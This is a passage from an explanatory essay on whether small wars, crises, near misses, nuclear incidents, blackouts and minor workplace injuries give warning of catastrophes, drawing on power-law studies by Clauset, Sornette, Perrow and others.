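All five data sets end in 2015 or earlier, so the results don't cover the recent wars in Ukraine, Ethiopia and Gaza. According to Spagat and colleagues, the hypothesis of no slowdown in wars in the top quarter by size would survive if four such wars began between 2012 and 2031. Five began in the previous twenty years. By March 2023 they thought that the war in Ukraine almost certainly belonged in the top quarter, but that it could not reverse the overall pattern alone. A database like Project Mars, which leaves out civilian deaths, might record far fewer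 deaths than the wars in Ethiopia and Gaza caused.

Data on interstate wars will take even longer to settle the question. Over twenty years, we would expect between two and three large wars at the average rate since 1823, and one or two at the long-peace rate.

### Terrorist attacks

The sizes of terrorist attacks also have a heavy tail, though a lighter one than the sizes of wars. Clauset cites *On the frequency of severe terrorist events*, his 2007 paper with Maxwell Young and Kristian Gleditsch, as evidence that a power law describes them well. Hanson's list gives an exponent of 1.4, which means that attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times rarer. That exponent is close to the one Richardson found for quarrels with fewer than 1,000 deaths, a range that includes almost all terrorist attacks.

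The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next deadliest attack. With an exponent of 1.4, about 8% of new records would be at least six times the old one. A jump of this size is therefore unusual but not extremely rare, though many people saw the attacks as outside any earlier pattern.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, estimated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 between 1968 and 2007. They fitted a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential to the upper tail of a worldwide database of attacks from those years, and got a chance of 11% to 35%. September 11 was therefore not an outlier, in the sense that the sizes and frequency of the smaller attacks were enough to make it a real possibility. However, Clauset and Woodard made the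 estimate after the event, and it is a long-run risk that gives no indication of when the attack would come.

The three curves roughly agreed about the past, but their forecasts were much less precise. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013), a published reply, reports that the estimated probability of another attack of this size between 2012 and 2021 ranged from 4% to 94%, depending on the curve and the assumed number of attacks.

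In a second reply with the same title, White (2013) doubted that long historical trends alone could predict rare attacks. According to the journal's *Editorial* (Paddock, 2013), discussants also questioned whether attacks are independent and come from a single distribution. Attacks may not be independent, since a successful one can inspire imitators or lead governments to tighten security. The calculation would then need a model of how terrorists and governments respond.

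## Do small conflicts and crises give warning of large wars?

The distribution of war sizes shows how often very large wars occur, but a government watching a new war needs to know whether that war will grow. A war can become large because it begins with intense fighting, lasts a long time, or escalates. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, which Clauset and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in August 2026, concludes that escalation is the main reason and that it is very hard to foresee.

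### How wars grow

Clauset and colleagues used yearly estimates of battle deaths for 299 civil wars and 22 wars involving a state outside its own borders, mostly interstate wars, between 1946 and 2008. The data include any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. If x_t is the number of deaths in year t, the escalation factor is

λ_t = x_(t+1) / x_t

During most of Guatemala's civil war, for example, about 2,000 people died each year. In the early 1980s annual deaths rose to 10,000, a factor of 5, and then fell back to about 2,000, a factor of 0.2. A war's total deaths therefore depend on how many people die in its first year, how long it lasts, and the factors by which annual deaths change during it.

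In 44% of cases the factor was exactly 1, though this is partly because the data sometimes spread a war's total evenly over several years. The other factors were close to symmetric, with a tenfold rise about as common as a tenfold fall. Both tails fit a power law with a = 1.1. This is enough to work out the chance that deaths rise at least tenfold from one year to the next. The chance of any change is 56%, half of changes are rises, and a share of 10^(−1.1) of rises are tenfold or more:

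0.56 × 0.5 × 10^(−1.1) ≈ 0.022

The fitted curve gives a chance of about 2.2% a year for a tenfold jump. The paper's discussion gives 1%, so the curve may slightly overstate the chance of large jumps. A ten-year war has nine year-to-year changes, and at 2.2% each, the chance of at least one tenfold jump is about 18%.

Civil wars with more than about 500 deaths a year tended to de-escalate, perhaps because a single country has a limited number of people who can fight and rebels have few resources. Interstate wars showed no such tendency, perhaps because states can raise taxes and conscript soldiers, and their allies can join in. However, the evidence on interstate wars consists of only 97 yearly changes from 18 conflicts, compared with 1,415 changes for civil wars, so a modest tendency to de-escalate could easily go unnoticed.

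To test whether escalation was necessary, Clauset and colleagues simulated wars without it, multiplying first-year deaths by the number of years. The simulation produced too few civil wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths. It produced about the right number of the largest civil wars, although they write in their discussion that it fails to reproduce these too. They call this match misleading because the simulation leaves out the tendency of large civil wars to de-escalate. When they added escalation factors drawn from the real data, the simulated sizes closely matched the whole distribution, without any fitted parameters.

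For interstate wars, the simulation without escalation produced no very large wars. Clauset and colleagues had too little yearly data to build a separate model, so they took first-year deaths from civil wars, multiplied them by 20, and applied the civil-war escalation factors. The results were close to the real sizes of the 95 wars since 1823. Drawing two escalation factors a year instead of one brought them closer, but would also raise the chance of a tenfold jump, to nearly 5%. Because they made these adjustments specifically for interstate wars, the match is weaker evidence than the one for civil wars. It shows only that escalation could account for the great wars.

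### Could anyone spot a great war at its start?

On this model, the current level of fighting helps predict whether a war will become very large. A war with 10,000 deaths a year has about a one in 45 chance of reaching 100,000 the next year. For a war with 100 deaths a year, which would have to grow a thousandfold, the chance is about one in 7,000. But the level barely helps predict whether an interstate war will grow or shrink, so an observer would rate many wars as dangerous for each one that became enormous.

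The paper's forecasts are highly uncertain. Clauset and colleagues simulated many possible futures for civil wars in Turkey, Ethiopia and Myanmar that were still going on in 2008, starting from that year's deaths. Each war had about a 9% chance of ending in any given year. Some simulated wars escalated dramatically, while others barely changed. For hypothetical new civil wars in the United States, China, India and Nigeria, most simulated totals fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000 deaths. Such wide ranges reflect the uncertainty, but almost any outcome would be consistent with them.

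Knowing more about a conflict may not make its death toll much easier to predict. Niraj Kushwaha, Eddie Lee and their team used machine learning to sort nearly three decades of African conflicts into three types, based on features such as population density, climate and infrastructure. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Modern Algorithms Still Struggle to Forecast Conflict*, a conflict's type gave almost no indication of how deadly it became.

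Yearly data also don't show how quickly a great war can begin. About 27,000 French soldiers died on 22 August 1914, less than three weeks after Germany declared war on France, so even perfect data on the first year's deaths would have come much too late to give warning.

### How often do disputes become wars?

The threats and clashes that precede a war might give an earlier warning. The Correlates of War project catalogues about 2,300 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. It also lists 95 interstate wars for nearly the same period, or about one war for every 25 disputes (4%). This figure is rough because several disputes can merge into one war and the catalogue counts threats as well as shooting.

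The rate of war per dispute is more useful here than the rate per pair of states. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*, from a University of California conflict research institute, points out that analysts want to know how often situations get worse once troops are moving or leaders are issuing deadlines, and rarely need to know whether a random pair of countries will go to war. In a world of 200 states, a new war every two years or so gives the average pair about a 1 in 38,000 chance of starting a war each year. A 4% chance of war in a dispute is around 1,500 times as high, but much of that difference comes from counting pairs such as Bolivia and Laos that were never likely to fight.

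The rate also varies greatly between pairs of countries. Russia and the United States had at least 40 conflicts between 1816 and 2014 in the Correlates of War data, and none became an interstate war between them. India and Pakistan had at least 34, of which four (about 12%) became wars, in 1947, 1965, 1971 and 1999. For the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, 12% was therefore a better starting estimate of the chance of war than 4%.

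Very few wars then become catastrophic. On Clauset's curve, about one new interstate war in 100 would kill as many people in battle as the Second World War, or about one dispute in 2,500. Braumoeller used a higher threshold, battle deaths above 1% of the world's population. According to *International conflict isn't declining, new analysis finds* (2019), he put the chance of such a war at about 13% per century if 50 wars begin in that time. That is about one war in 360.

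The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), which counts conflicts that cause at least 25 battle deaths in a year, recorded eight between states in 2025. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that this was double the previous year's number and the highest since the records began in 1946. If these conflicts were as likely to grow as earlier ones, the risk of a great war would have risen in proportion. But several were brief exchanges of strikes, which may be less likely to grow. Shawn Davies, an analyst at UCDP, says in UNIAN's *Грозит ли миру Третья мировая*, a Ukrainian news report, that more conflicts between states increase the risk of a wider war, but that a truly global one remains a remote possibility.

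By contrast, the number of conflicts between non-state groups such as drug cartels kept falling, and these conflicts caused fewer deaths in 2025 than in any year since 2013 (Gunnarsson 2026, *UCDP*). Anyone using small conflicts to warn of large wars would therefore have to decide which kind to watch.

### Do conflicts come in clusters?

If outbreaks of war worldwide follow a Poisson process, as Richardson claimed and Clauset largely confirmed, a war in one place gives no warning of when the next will begin elsewhere. The pattern is different within a pair of states. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measured 2,369 intervals from the end of one conflict to the start of the next between the same two states, counting disputes as well as wars.

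These intervals fit a power law with a density exponent of about 1.3 between about 250 days and 55 years. Conflicts between the same two states therefore tend to come in bursts separated by long gaps. Among intervals in this range, the fitted curve implies that two states had a 27% chance of a new conflict in the next year after one year without conflict, and a 7% chance after ten.

This drop may be partly because some pairs are more hostile than others. If each pair had its own constant rate, the hostile pairs would soon fight again, and those still at peace after ten years would mostly be the friendlier ones. Okamoto and colleagues therefore tested seven pairs separately. A power law was plausible for all seven. A constant rate would produce an exponential distribution, which they could rule out for only three pairs: China and the United States, Iran and Iraq, and Russia and the United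 States. Each pair had only 20 to 39 intervals, so the evidence for bursts within a single pair is suggestive at best.

Conflicts between the same two states can cluster in time even if outbreaks worldwide follow a Poisson process. If many pairs of states have bursts of conflict at unrelated times, the bursts overlap and the combined sequence looks random. Okamoto and colleagues measured the intervals between outbreaks worldwide, regardless of which states were fighting. In each of five historical periods, an exponential distribution, which a Poisson process would produce, fitted the intervals better than a power law.

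A recent dispute between two states is a useful warning of another dispute between them, but it is less clear that it warns of a war. Okamoto and colleagues found no tendency for short intervals between disputes to follow other short ones, so a series of disputes did not speed up as it went on. They did not test whether the disputes grew larger. They also assumed that pairs of states behave independently. That independence makes ordinary wars look random, but it broke down in the largest ones, the two world wars, when alliances drew in many countries almost at once.

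### Did the crises of 1905–1913 warn of 1914?

The years before the First World War seem to be a clear case of small crises leading to a catastrophe. Germany challenged France over Morocco in 1905 and again in 1911. Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, and Russia dropped its objections in 1909 under German pressure. Austria-Hungary and Russia called up extra troops during the Balkan war of 1912. In 1913 Austria-Hungary threatened Montenegro over the town of Scutari, then gave Serbia an ultimatum to withdraw from Albania.

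All six crises ended without a war between great powers. In October 1913 Serbia accepted the ultimatum, and nine months later Austria-Hungary sent it another. An observer in early 1914 could have concluded either that Europe was heading for war or that its diplomats knew how to avoid one. Investors seem to have leaned towards the second view. A 2006 study of bond prices by the historian Niall Ferguson found that the market did not react strongly to the danger until late July 1914. Kaiser Wilhelm II also underestimated the danger. According to The Straits Times' *A third world war is plausible. Here’s how to avoid one*, he expected a short war in the Balkans, doubted that many other countries would join, and went on holiday.

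A forward test needs similar crises from other periods. An informal list might add the European war scares of 1875 and 1887, the Anglo-Russian clash at Panjdeh in 1885, and the Anglo-French confrontation at Fashoda in 1898. It might also include the crises over the Rhineland, Austria, the Sudetenland and the German occupation of Prague in the 1930s, and those over Berlin in 1948 and 1961, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973 during the Cold War. With the six before 1914, that makes 18 crises that passed without a general war. Adding July 1914 and August 1939, which led to general wars, gives a rate of about one in ten great-power crises, though another historian would choose different crises and get a different rate.

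Runs of crises may be a better warning than single crises. General wars followed the runs of 1905–1913 and 1936–1939, but not the run of 1948–1962. Two out of three is a much higher rate than one in ten, but the sample is tiny, and nuclear weapons may explain the exception.

Each crisis in a series could plausibly make the next one more dangerous. Russia's humiliation in 1909 made its leaders less willing to back down in 1914, and each crisis encouraged the powers to arm and to plan with their allies. In *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983), Russell Leng followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three successive crises and found that their bargaining usually became more coercive. But his sample excluded pairs that settled their quarrel after one or two crises, as Britain and France did when they resolved their colonial disputes in 1904, six years after nearly fighting over Fashoda.

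### Nuclear near misses

No two states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other, so forecasters have to rely on near misses. Two of the best known were false alarms.

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a massive Soviet attack. Senior officers held an emergency conference, missile crews went on higher alert, and about ten fighter aircraft took off. The president's emergency command plane also took off, without the president on board. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the satellite and radar data directly and found no sign of any missiles. Software simulating an attack for an exercise had fed into the live warning system.

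On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations were very tense. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches, so he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

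One reading is that the safeguards worked. In 1979 the officers compared the screens with independent sensors, as their procedures required, and the error soon became obvious. The Russian government has said that no one would have ordered a launch in 1983 on the evidence of a single system. Petrov's superiors could also have waited for the radars.

The other reading is that people were lucky. Radars could confirm an attack only minutes before the missiles landed, which left leaders little time to think. Petrov believed that a different officer on duty that night would have reported an attack. In *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), Patricia Lewis, Heather Williams and colleagues at the British think tank Chatham House examined 13 cases of near nuclear use and concluded that individual judgement, sometimes against protocol, had prevented disaster several times.

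In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan gives the strongest reason to doubt the safeguards. He found in US military records that safety measures sometimes created dangers of their own. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

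Sagan also describes a false alarm on 28 October 1962, when a radar station in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida. Operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon. Simulated data also caused the NORAD alarm seventeen years later, so the first incident can reasonably be called a warning of the second. But neither incident shows how likely a false alarm is to end in a launch.

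That no near miss has led to war is only weak evidence about which reading is right. If each of the 13 Chatham House cases had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear use, there would still be a 25% chance that all 13 passed safely. If each had a 1% chance, that would rise to 88%. The safe outcomes therefore favour the lower risk by only about 3.5 to 1, even before considering that a large nuclear war might have left nobody to count the cases.

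Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, used such incidents to estimate the probability of a full-scale nuclear war in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008). He counted three events in 50 years that could have set off a crisis like the one over Cuba. One of them did, which gives a rate of 2% a year. He then assumed a 10% to 50% chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon, and the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a probability between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, or one war every 200 to 5,000 years.

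All of that 25-fold range comes from the last two steps, whose probabilities are estimated by judgement because neither step has ever happened. The years without a nuclear war hardly narrow the range. The chance of getting from 1949, when the Soviet Union first tested a bomb, to 2026 without a nuclear war would be about 68% if the risk were 0.5% a year and about 98% if it were 0.02%. By the 3/n rule alone, those 77 years rule out only risks above about 4% a year.

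## How are the sizes of engineering disasters distributed?

The sizes of some kinds of engineering disaster are as heavy-tailed as those of wars, while other kinds have a firm upper limit. Nuclear power is the most closely studied heavy-tailed case, but researchers still disagree about how often its worst accidents will happen.

### What nuclear accidents cost

In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette analysed 216 accidents and incidents between 1952 and 2014, at sites ranging from uranium mills to waste stores. They measured the size of each event by its cost in dollars, which included destroyed property, clean-up, evacuation, lost production, fines and $6 million for each death, according to an earlier draft (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015). They concentrated on the 104 events that cost at least $20 million, because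 many smaller ones go unreported.

The International Nuclear Event Scale is another way to measure the severity of nuclear accidents. Regulators rate events from 1 to 7, and each level should be about ten times as severe as the one below. But only half of the events studied had a rating, and the ratings matched the costs poorly. The Fukushima accident of 2011 would need a rating between 10 and 11 to match its cost.

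The base rate is the number of events each year divided by the number of reactors in operation. It fell from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and has since stayed near 0.003 events per reactor per year. With 388 reactors running, that is just over one event a year.

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), the full version of the study, reports that the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but that the distribution of costs developed a very heavy tail, with an exponent a between 0.5 and 0.6. Clauset's exponent for battle deaths in interstate wars, 0.53, is in the same range. With a = 0.55, about 12% of events that cost at least $20 million would cost at least $1 billion, so on average only seven or eight smaller ones would come before the first billion-dollar event. Chernobyl and Fukushima together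 account for 84% of all the costs in the data.

These figures are enough for a rough estimate of how often an accident as costly as Fukushima, at $166 billion, should happen. The expected number per year is

0.003 × 388 × (166,000 / 20)^(−a)

where the costs are in millions of dollars. This gives one every 80 years or so if a = 0.5 and one every 190 years if a = 0.6, or a 50% chance of at least one within about 55 or 135 years. Wheatley and colleagues, who used a range of models, put the 50% point at 60 to 150 years. Their estimate leaves out any safety improvements made since Fukushima. The years since then can't settle whether it is right, because even at these rates there was an 84% to 93% chance of getting from 2011 to 2026 without another such accident.

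An earlier study, *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2012), by contrast, found no significant change in the tail. It used a database of 99 events and estimated an exponent of about 0.7, with no significant difference between the periods before Three Mile Island, between that accident and Chernobyl, and after Chernobyl. Both studies found that accidents became rarer, but that those that still happened were no less likely than before to grow very large.

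Sornette and colleagues offer a simple model that helps explain this. An accident starts with some small amount of damage and meets a series of safety barriers. At each barrier it breaks through with probability β, and each time it does, the damage grows by a factor Λ. The probability of breaking through at least n barriers is β^n, and the damage is then about Λ^n times the initial damage. If both numbers are the same at every barrier, this is a power law with

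a = ln(1/β) / ln(Λ)

If three accidents in ten break through each barrier and the damage grows tenfold each time, a is 0.52. Better maintenance might halve the number of accidents that start, but a would stay the same. To make the tail lighter, engineers would have to strengthen the barriers. If only one accident in ten broke through each, a would rise to 1.

### Dragon kings

Wheatley and colleagues suspect that even a power law this heavy underestimates the largest accidents. They call these accidents "dragon kings", Sornette's term for extreme events that some additional mechanism has made too large to fit the power law that smaller events follow. A reactor could plausibly have such a mechanism, because the containment building keeps most of the radioactive material inside until the building fails, and then a large share can escape.

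Their best evidence comes from radiation releases. In the 2015 draft, the four largest releases (Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and a 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union) are similar in size and at least a hundred times larger than any other in the data. A model with a separate group of very large releases fits significantly better than a power law alone (p = 0.04). The evidence from costs is weaker, with p-values around 0.1.

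This is weak evidence for a separate class of accident. The radiation test used only 15 events, and two of the four dragon kings, Kyshtym and Three Mile Island, are doubtful. Kyshtym happened at a weapons plant, and Wheatley and Sornette later excluded weapons plants from their count of core-melt accidents because those plants had run under radically different conditions. Sornette and colleagues had earlier excluded Three Mile Island from their count of large releases because little radioactive gas and iodine escaped.

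Sornette has argued that dragon kings may be easier to predict than other extreme events, because the process that amplifies them may leave detectable signs. In a reactor, those signs might appear only after the accident had begun.

### Core melts, predicted and observed

Nuclear engineers usually estimate risk from the bottom up, using probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a power cut, trace what happens if each safety system works or fails, and add up the probabilities of all the sequences that end with a damaged core. The assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers more than 200 initiating events and millions of sequences. Sornette and colleagues report that the estimated probability of core damage is typically between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per reactor-year, and about one in a million for the newest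 plants.

The historical rate of core melts is higher. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) counts five in 15,000 reactor-years at commercial plants: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95% range from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000.

Whether this contradicts the predictions depends partly on how one counts Fukushima. If the true rate were one melt per 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of five or more melts in 15,000 reactor-years would be only 2%. But a single tsunami caused all three melts at Fukushima, so it is more reasonable to count three accidents in total, and the chance of three or more is 19%. A rate of one in 100,000 is much harder to defend as an average over the whole history, because it would make the chance of three or more accidents about one in 2,000.

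Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated a similar rate of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. They warned that more than one such accident could happen within a decade. None has happened at a commercial plant since, but at their rate the chance of a decade without one was about one in three.

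Specialists in risk assessment reply that many assessments leave out earthquakes, floods and other external events, so comparing them with a record that includes Fukushima is unfair. They add that engineers use the assessments mainly to find weak points and compare designs, and don't expect them to give the true overall risk. Some nuclear experts argue that no historical rate means much, because each reactor is different and operators change the plants after every accident. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers face the same problem with their customers and still find stable patterns.

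The best of these objections is that an average over fifty years is a poor estimate of the present risk. Wheatley and colleagues (2018) added up the estimated chance that each recorded fault at a US plant would have led to core damage. The resulting rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island and has averaged about one per 17,000 reactor-years since 1980, which is close to what risk assessments predict. This finding weakens the case that Sornette and Wheatley made earlier. However, the chances assigned to each fault come from the same kind of model that the risk assessments use, and the US regulator's models missed 30% of the significant faults between 2000 and 2010.

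The industry also disputes how bad the accidents were. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that radiation from Fukushima killed nobody and that Three Mile Island had no adverse effects on health. Only Chernobyl would stand out among accidents at commercial plants if they were measured by immediate deaths from radiation. Much of the cost of nuclear accidents comes from the response to them, such as closing and refitting other reactors.

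*Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), which describes a later database of 870 civil events, puts the cost of Three Mile Island at $110–225 billion, most of it for safety improvements at plants around the world. The earlier study put it at about $11 billion. The new database also includes a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which began when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks, and puts its cost at $32–54 billion. On these estimates, two of the costliest events on record happened before 1980, so it is doubtful that the heavy tail appeared only after Three Mile Island.

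### Blackouts

Electricity grids have far more failures to study than nuclear plants. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Benjamin Carreras, David Newman, Ian Dobson and a colleague analysed 15 years of North American blackouts and found that their sizes have a power-law tail. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) cites similar results from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China.

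The tail is lighter for blackouts than for nuclear accidents. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman estimated a = 1.3 ± 0.3 for the number of customers who lost power in American blackouts, so a blackout ten times as large would be about 20 times rarer. The tail could be lighter still, because they could not rule out an exponential distribution.

Large blackouts grow from small faults when the failure of one line overloads others. Suppose three identical lines carry power to a city, and each can carry 100 megawatts. If the city uses 180 megawatts, each line carries 60. When lightning knocks out one line, its share moves to the other two, which then carry 90 each, and the city keeps its power. If the city uses 210 megawatts, the same lightning strike leaves the other two with 105 each. They overheat, automatic switches disconnect them to prevent damage, and the whole city goes dark. The fault is the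 same in both cases, so the size of the blackout depends on how heavily the lines were loaded.

In a real grid, a cascade of failures can pause long enough to give warning. On 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and disconnected between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m. The local utility's alarm software had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the situation was. A fourth line overloaded just before 4:06. By 4:13, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. The small failures began about an hour before the large one and led directly to it, but almost all of the blackout's spread happened in the last seven minutes, too fast for any operator to keep up.

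Some analyses do not produce a power law. Kornbluth, Cwilich and colleagues (2020), in *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid*, note that more recent models produce blackouts that are either very small or very large, with few in between. In their own simulations, the pattern depends on factors such as the lines' spare capacity and which overloaded lines fail first. This matters for warning because operators of a grid with few medium-sized blackouts would have little experience of anything between a local fault and a collapse.

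### Oil tankers and a physical limit

Oil spills from tankers have a maximum size, because a ship can't spill more than it carries. The International Tanker Owners Pollution Federation, an industry body that has kept records since the 1970s, lists the four largest spills as the *Atlantic Empress* in 1979 (287,000 tonnes), the *ABT Summer* in 1991 (260,000), the *Castillo de Bellver* in 1983 (252,000) and the *Amoco Cadiz* in 1978 (223,000). Each ship lost all or nearly all of its cargo.

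The largest of these is only 1.29 times the size of the fourth largest. Under a power law with a = 1, the chance that the top four events are this close in size is about 1%. The limit on cargo explains this much better. It also makes early disasters more informative about the size of later ones. The *Torrey Canyon* spilled 119,000 tonnes in 1967, and no tanker since has spilled 2.5 times as much.

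A limit like this applies only to one technology. A forecaster who had studied only tankers would have thought a spill as large as the one from the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster impossible. In 2010, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig, and US government scientists estimated that about 4.9 million barrels escaped, more than twice as much as in the worst tanker spill.

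### Why are the tails heavy?

There are three well-known explanations for why complex systems have very large failures, and each has different implications for whether small failures give warning.

Self-organised criticality is the idea that some systems drift by themselves towards a state in which a small disturbance can have effects of any size. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld introduced it in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. Grains fall one at a time, and the pile gets steeper until avalanches carry away as much sand as arrives. Most avalanches move only a few grains, but some move most of the pile, and their sizes follow a power law.

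Carreras, Dobson and their colleagues think power grids behave similarly. Demand grows until lines begin to fail, engineers strengthen those lines, and demand grows again. The grid therefore stays close to the point where faults spread.

If they are right, the common-cause claim is true for blackouts, since large ones start in the same way as small ones, but the starting fault doesn't indicate how far the failure will spread. Operators would learn more by measuring how close the lines are to their limits than by counting small outages. Preventing small blackouts could make large ones more likely, if it lets the load on the grid build up further.

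Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, propose almost the opposite, that heavy tails result from good design. Engineers protect a system against the hazards they expect, which leaves it very sensitive to design flaws and to hazards they didn't anticipate. For example, a forester with a limited budget for firebreaks builds most of them in the northern half of the forest, where lightning often strikes, and few in the south, where it rarely does. The north then has many small fires, while the rare fire in the south burns for miles.

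In such a system, small failures can mislead. A hundred small fires in the north show that the firebreaks there work, but not what would happen in the south. Similarly, the Fukushima reactors shut down safely after the earthquake, which their designers had prepared for, but the tsunami was much higher than the plant could withstand.

However, the theory doesn't fully explain why the sizes should follow a power law in particular. *Re-inventing Willis* shows that Carlson and Doyle's model produces a power law for failure sizes only if one assumes power laws elsewhere in it. Their broader point about unexpected hazards doesn't depend on the power law.

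The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a third explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that have both complex interactions, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, where each step follows the last too quickly for people to intervene. A nuclear plant has both features. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so mistakes there rarely spread.

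An incident at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 1990 shows what Perrow had in mind. A truck backed into a column that supported a power line, and one of the reactors lost its outside electricity. Its available emergency generator started but shut itself down after a minute and a half. The reactor's vital equipment had no power for more than 15 minutes, and the coolant began to heat up. Truck collisions and generator failures are both common, but few people would have listed this combination in advance.

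Perrow thought that small failures nearly always come before a disaster but are poor warnings, because thousands of similar failures lead to nothing and nobody can tell which ones will combine. Adding safety devices may not help much, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. Rose and Sweeting say their results support Perrow's theory. But we would also expect a steady rate of core melts if designers kept underestimating tsunamis, and the apparent fall in risk at American plants since 1979 suggests that accidents are less inevitable than Perrow thought.

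Self-organised criticality and highly optimised tolerance both produce power laws, so researchers have to look at how individual accidents grew to tell which explanation is right. The answer probably varies from accident to accident. The 2003 blackout spread through heavily loaded lines, as in a sandpile, while the Fukushima accident resulted from a gap in the design.

### Where the power law breaks down

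The size of any engineering disaster has some physical limit, but for many technologies nobody knows what it is. A blackout can't spread beyond the connected grid, but grids keep growing, and a blackout in India in 2012 affected more than 600 million people. Wheatley and colleagues estimated that nuclear accidents cost an average of $1.5 billion a year if none can be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly as Fukushima. We can't tell from past accidents which of these assumptions about the worst case is right.

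Technology also changes faster than data on large accidents can accumulate. Most of the reactors in the nuclear data use designs from the 1960s to the 1980s. The World Nuclear Association cites a calculation that large radiation releases are 1,600 times less frequent for the newest designs than for the earliest ones as first built. Such a large improvement would make the old accident rate almost irrelevant, but confirming it would take many thousands of reactor-years without a large release.

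Changes in reporting can look like changes in safety. French operators alone report about 12,000 events a year, most of which never reach an international database. In the database of 870 civil events, North American plants account for 55% of the events relevant to reactor safety but only 29% of the world's reactor-years, which may be because US regulators publish more. If plants began to report more small accidents after Three Mile Island, the median cost would have fallen even if the accidents had stayed the same. Wheatley and colleagues accept that better reporting probably explains part of the fall.

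## Do minor injuries at work predict deaths?

Most workplaces go many years without a death, so managers usually judge safety by counting lesser injuries. The idea goes back to *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), by the insurance man Heinrich. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

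Frank Bird produced another version in the late 1960s, from about 1.7 million accident reports by almost 300 companies. His ratio is 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damage property and 600 near misses for each serious injury. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) reports that Bird and his co-author George Germain claimed that preventing near misses and minor incidents would reduce serious injuries in proportion. Their claim depends on minor and serious incidents having the same causes, but the ratio only describes how often each occurs.

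### Where the ratio came from

Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his data are lost. In *Reviewing Heinrich*, Manuele (2011) compared the four editions of Heinrich's book and found that he kept changing his description of the 330 accidents without explaining why. In 1931 he wrote that they all had the same cause. In the second edition he wrote only that they were of the same kind, and in the third he added that they involved the same person. Heinrich first said in 1959 that he had studied more than 5,000 cases. By his ratio, over 4,500 of these would have injured nobody, and Manuele doubts that anyone recorded so many such accidents.

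Heinrich also counted as a "major injury" any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation official, and he noted that most were not deaths, fractures or lost limbs. British figures for 1995–96, which Rebbitt reproduces, show 207 major injuries, 1,402 injuries that kept people off work for several days and 2,754 minor injuries for every death. So even a correct version of Heinrich's ratio would not show how many minor injuries occur for each death.

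The ratio also varies widely between industries. In British data from the early 1990s, there were 48 accidents without injury for each officially reportable injury in food manufacturing, 126 in oil production, 195 in a hospital and 3,569 in construction. Some of this variation may come from how carefully people kept records, but hazards also differ in how often they kill. Neil McManus's *Safety and Health in Confined Spaces* (1998) gives only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death in places such as tanks and sewers. Manuele gives the example of a builder who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor. The fall would probably kill him, but Heinrich's ratio would give him a 10 in 11 chance of being unhurt.

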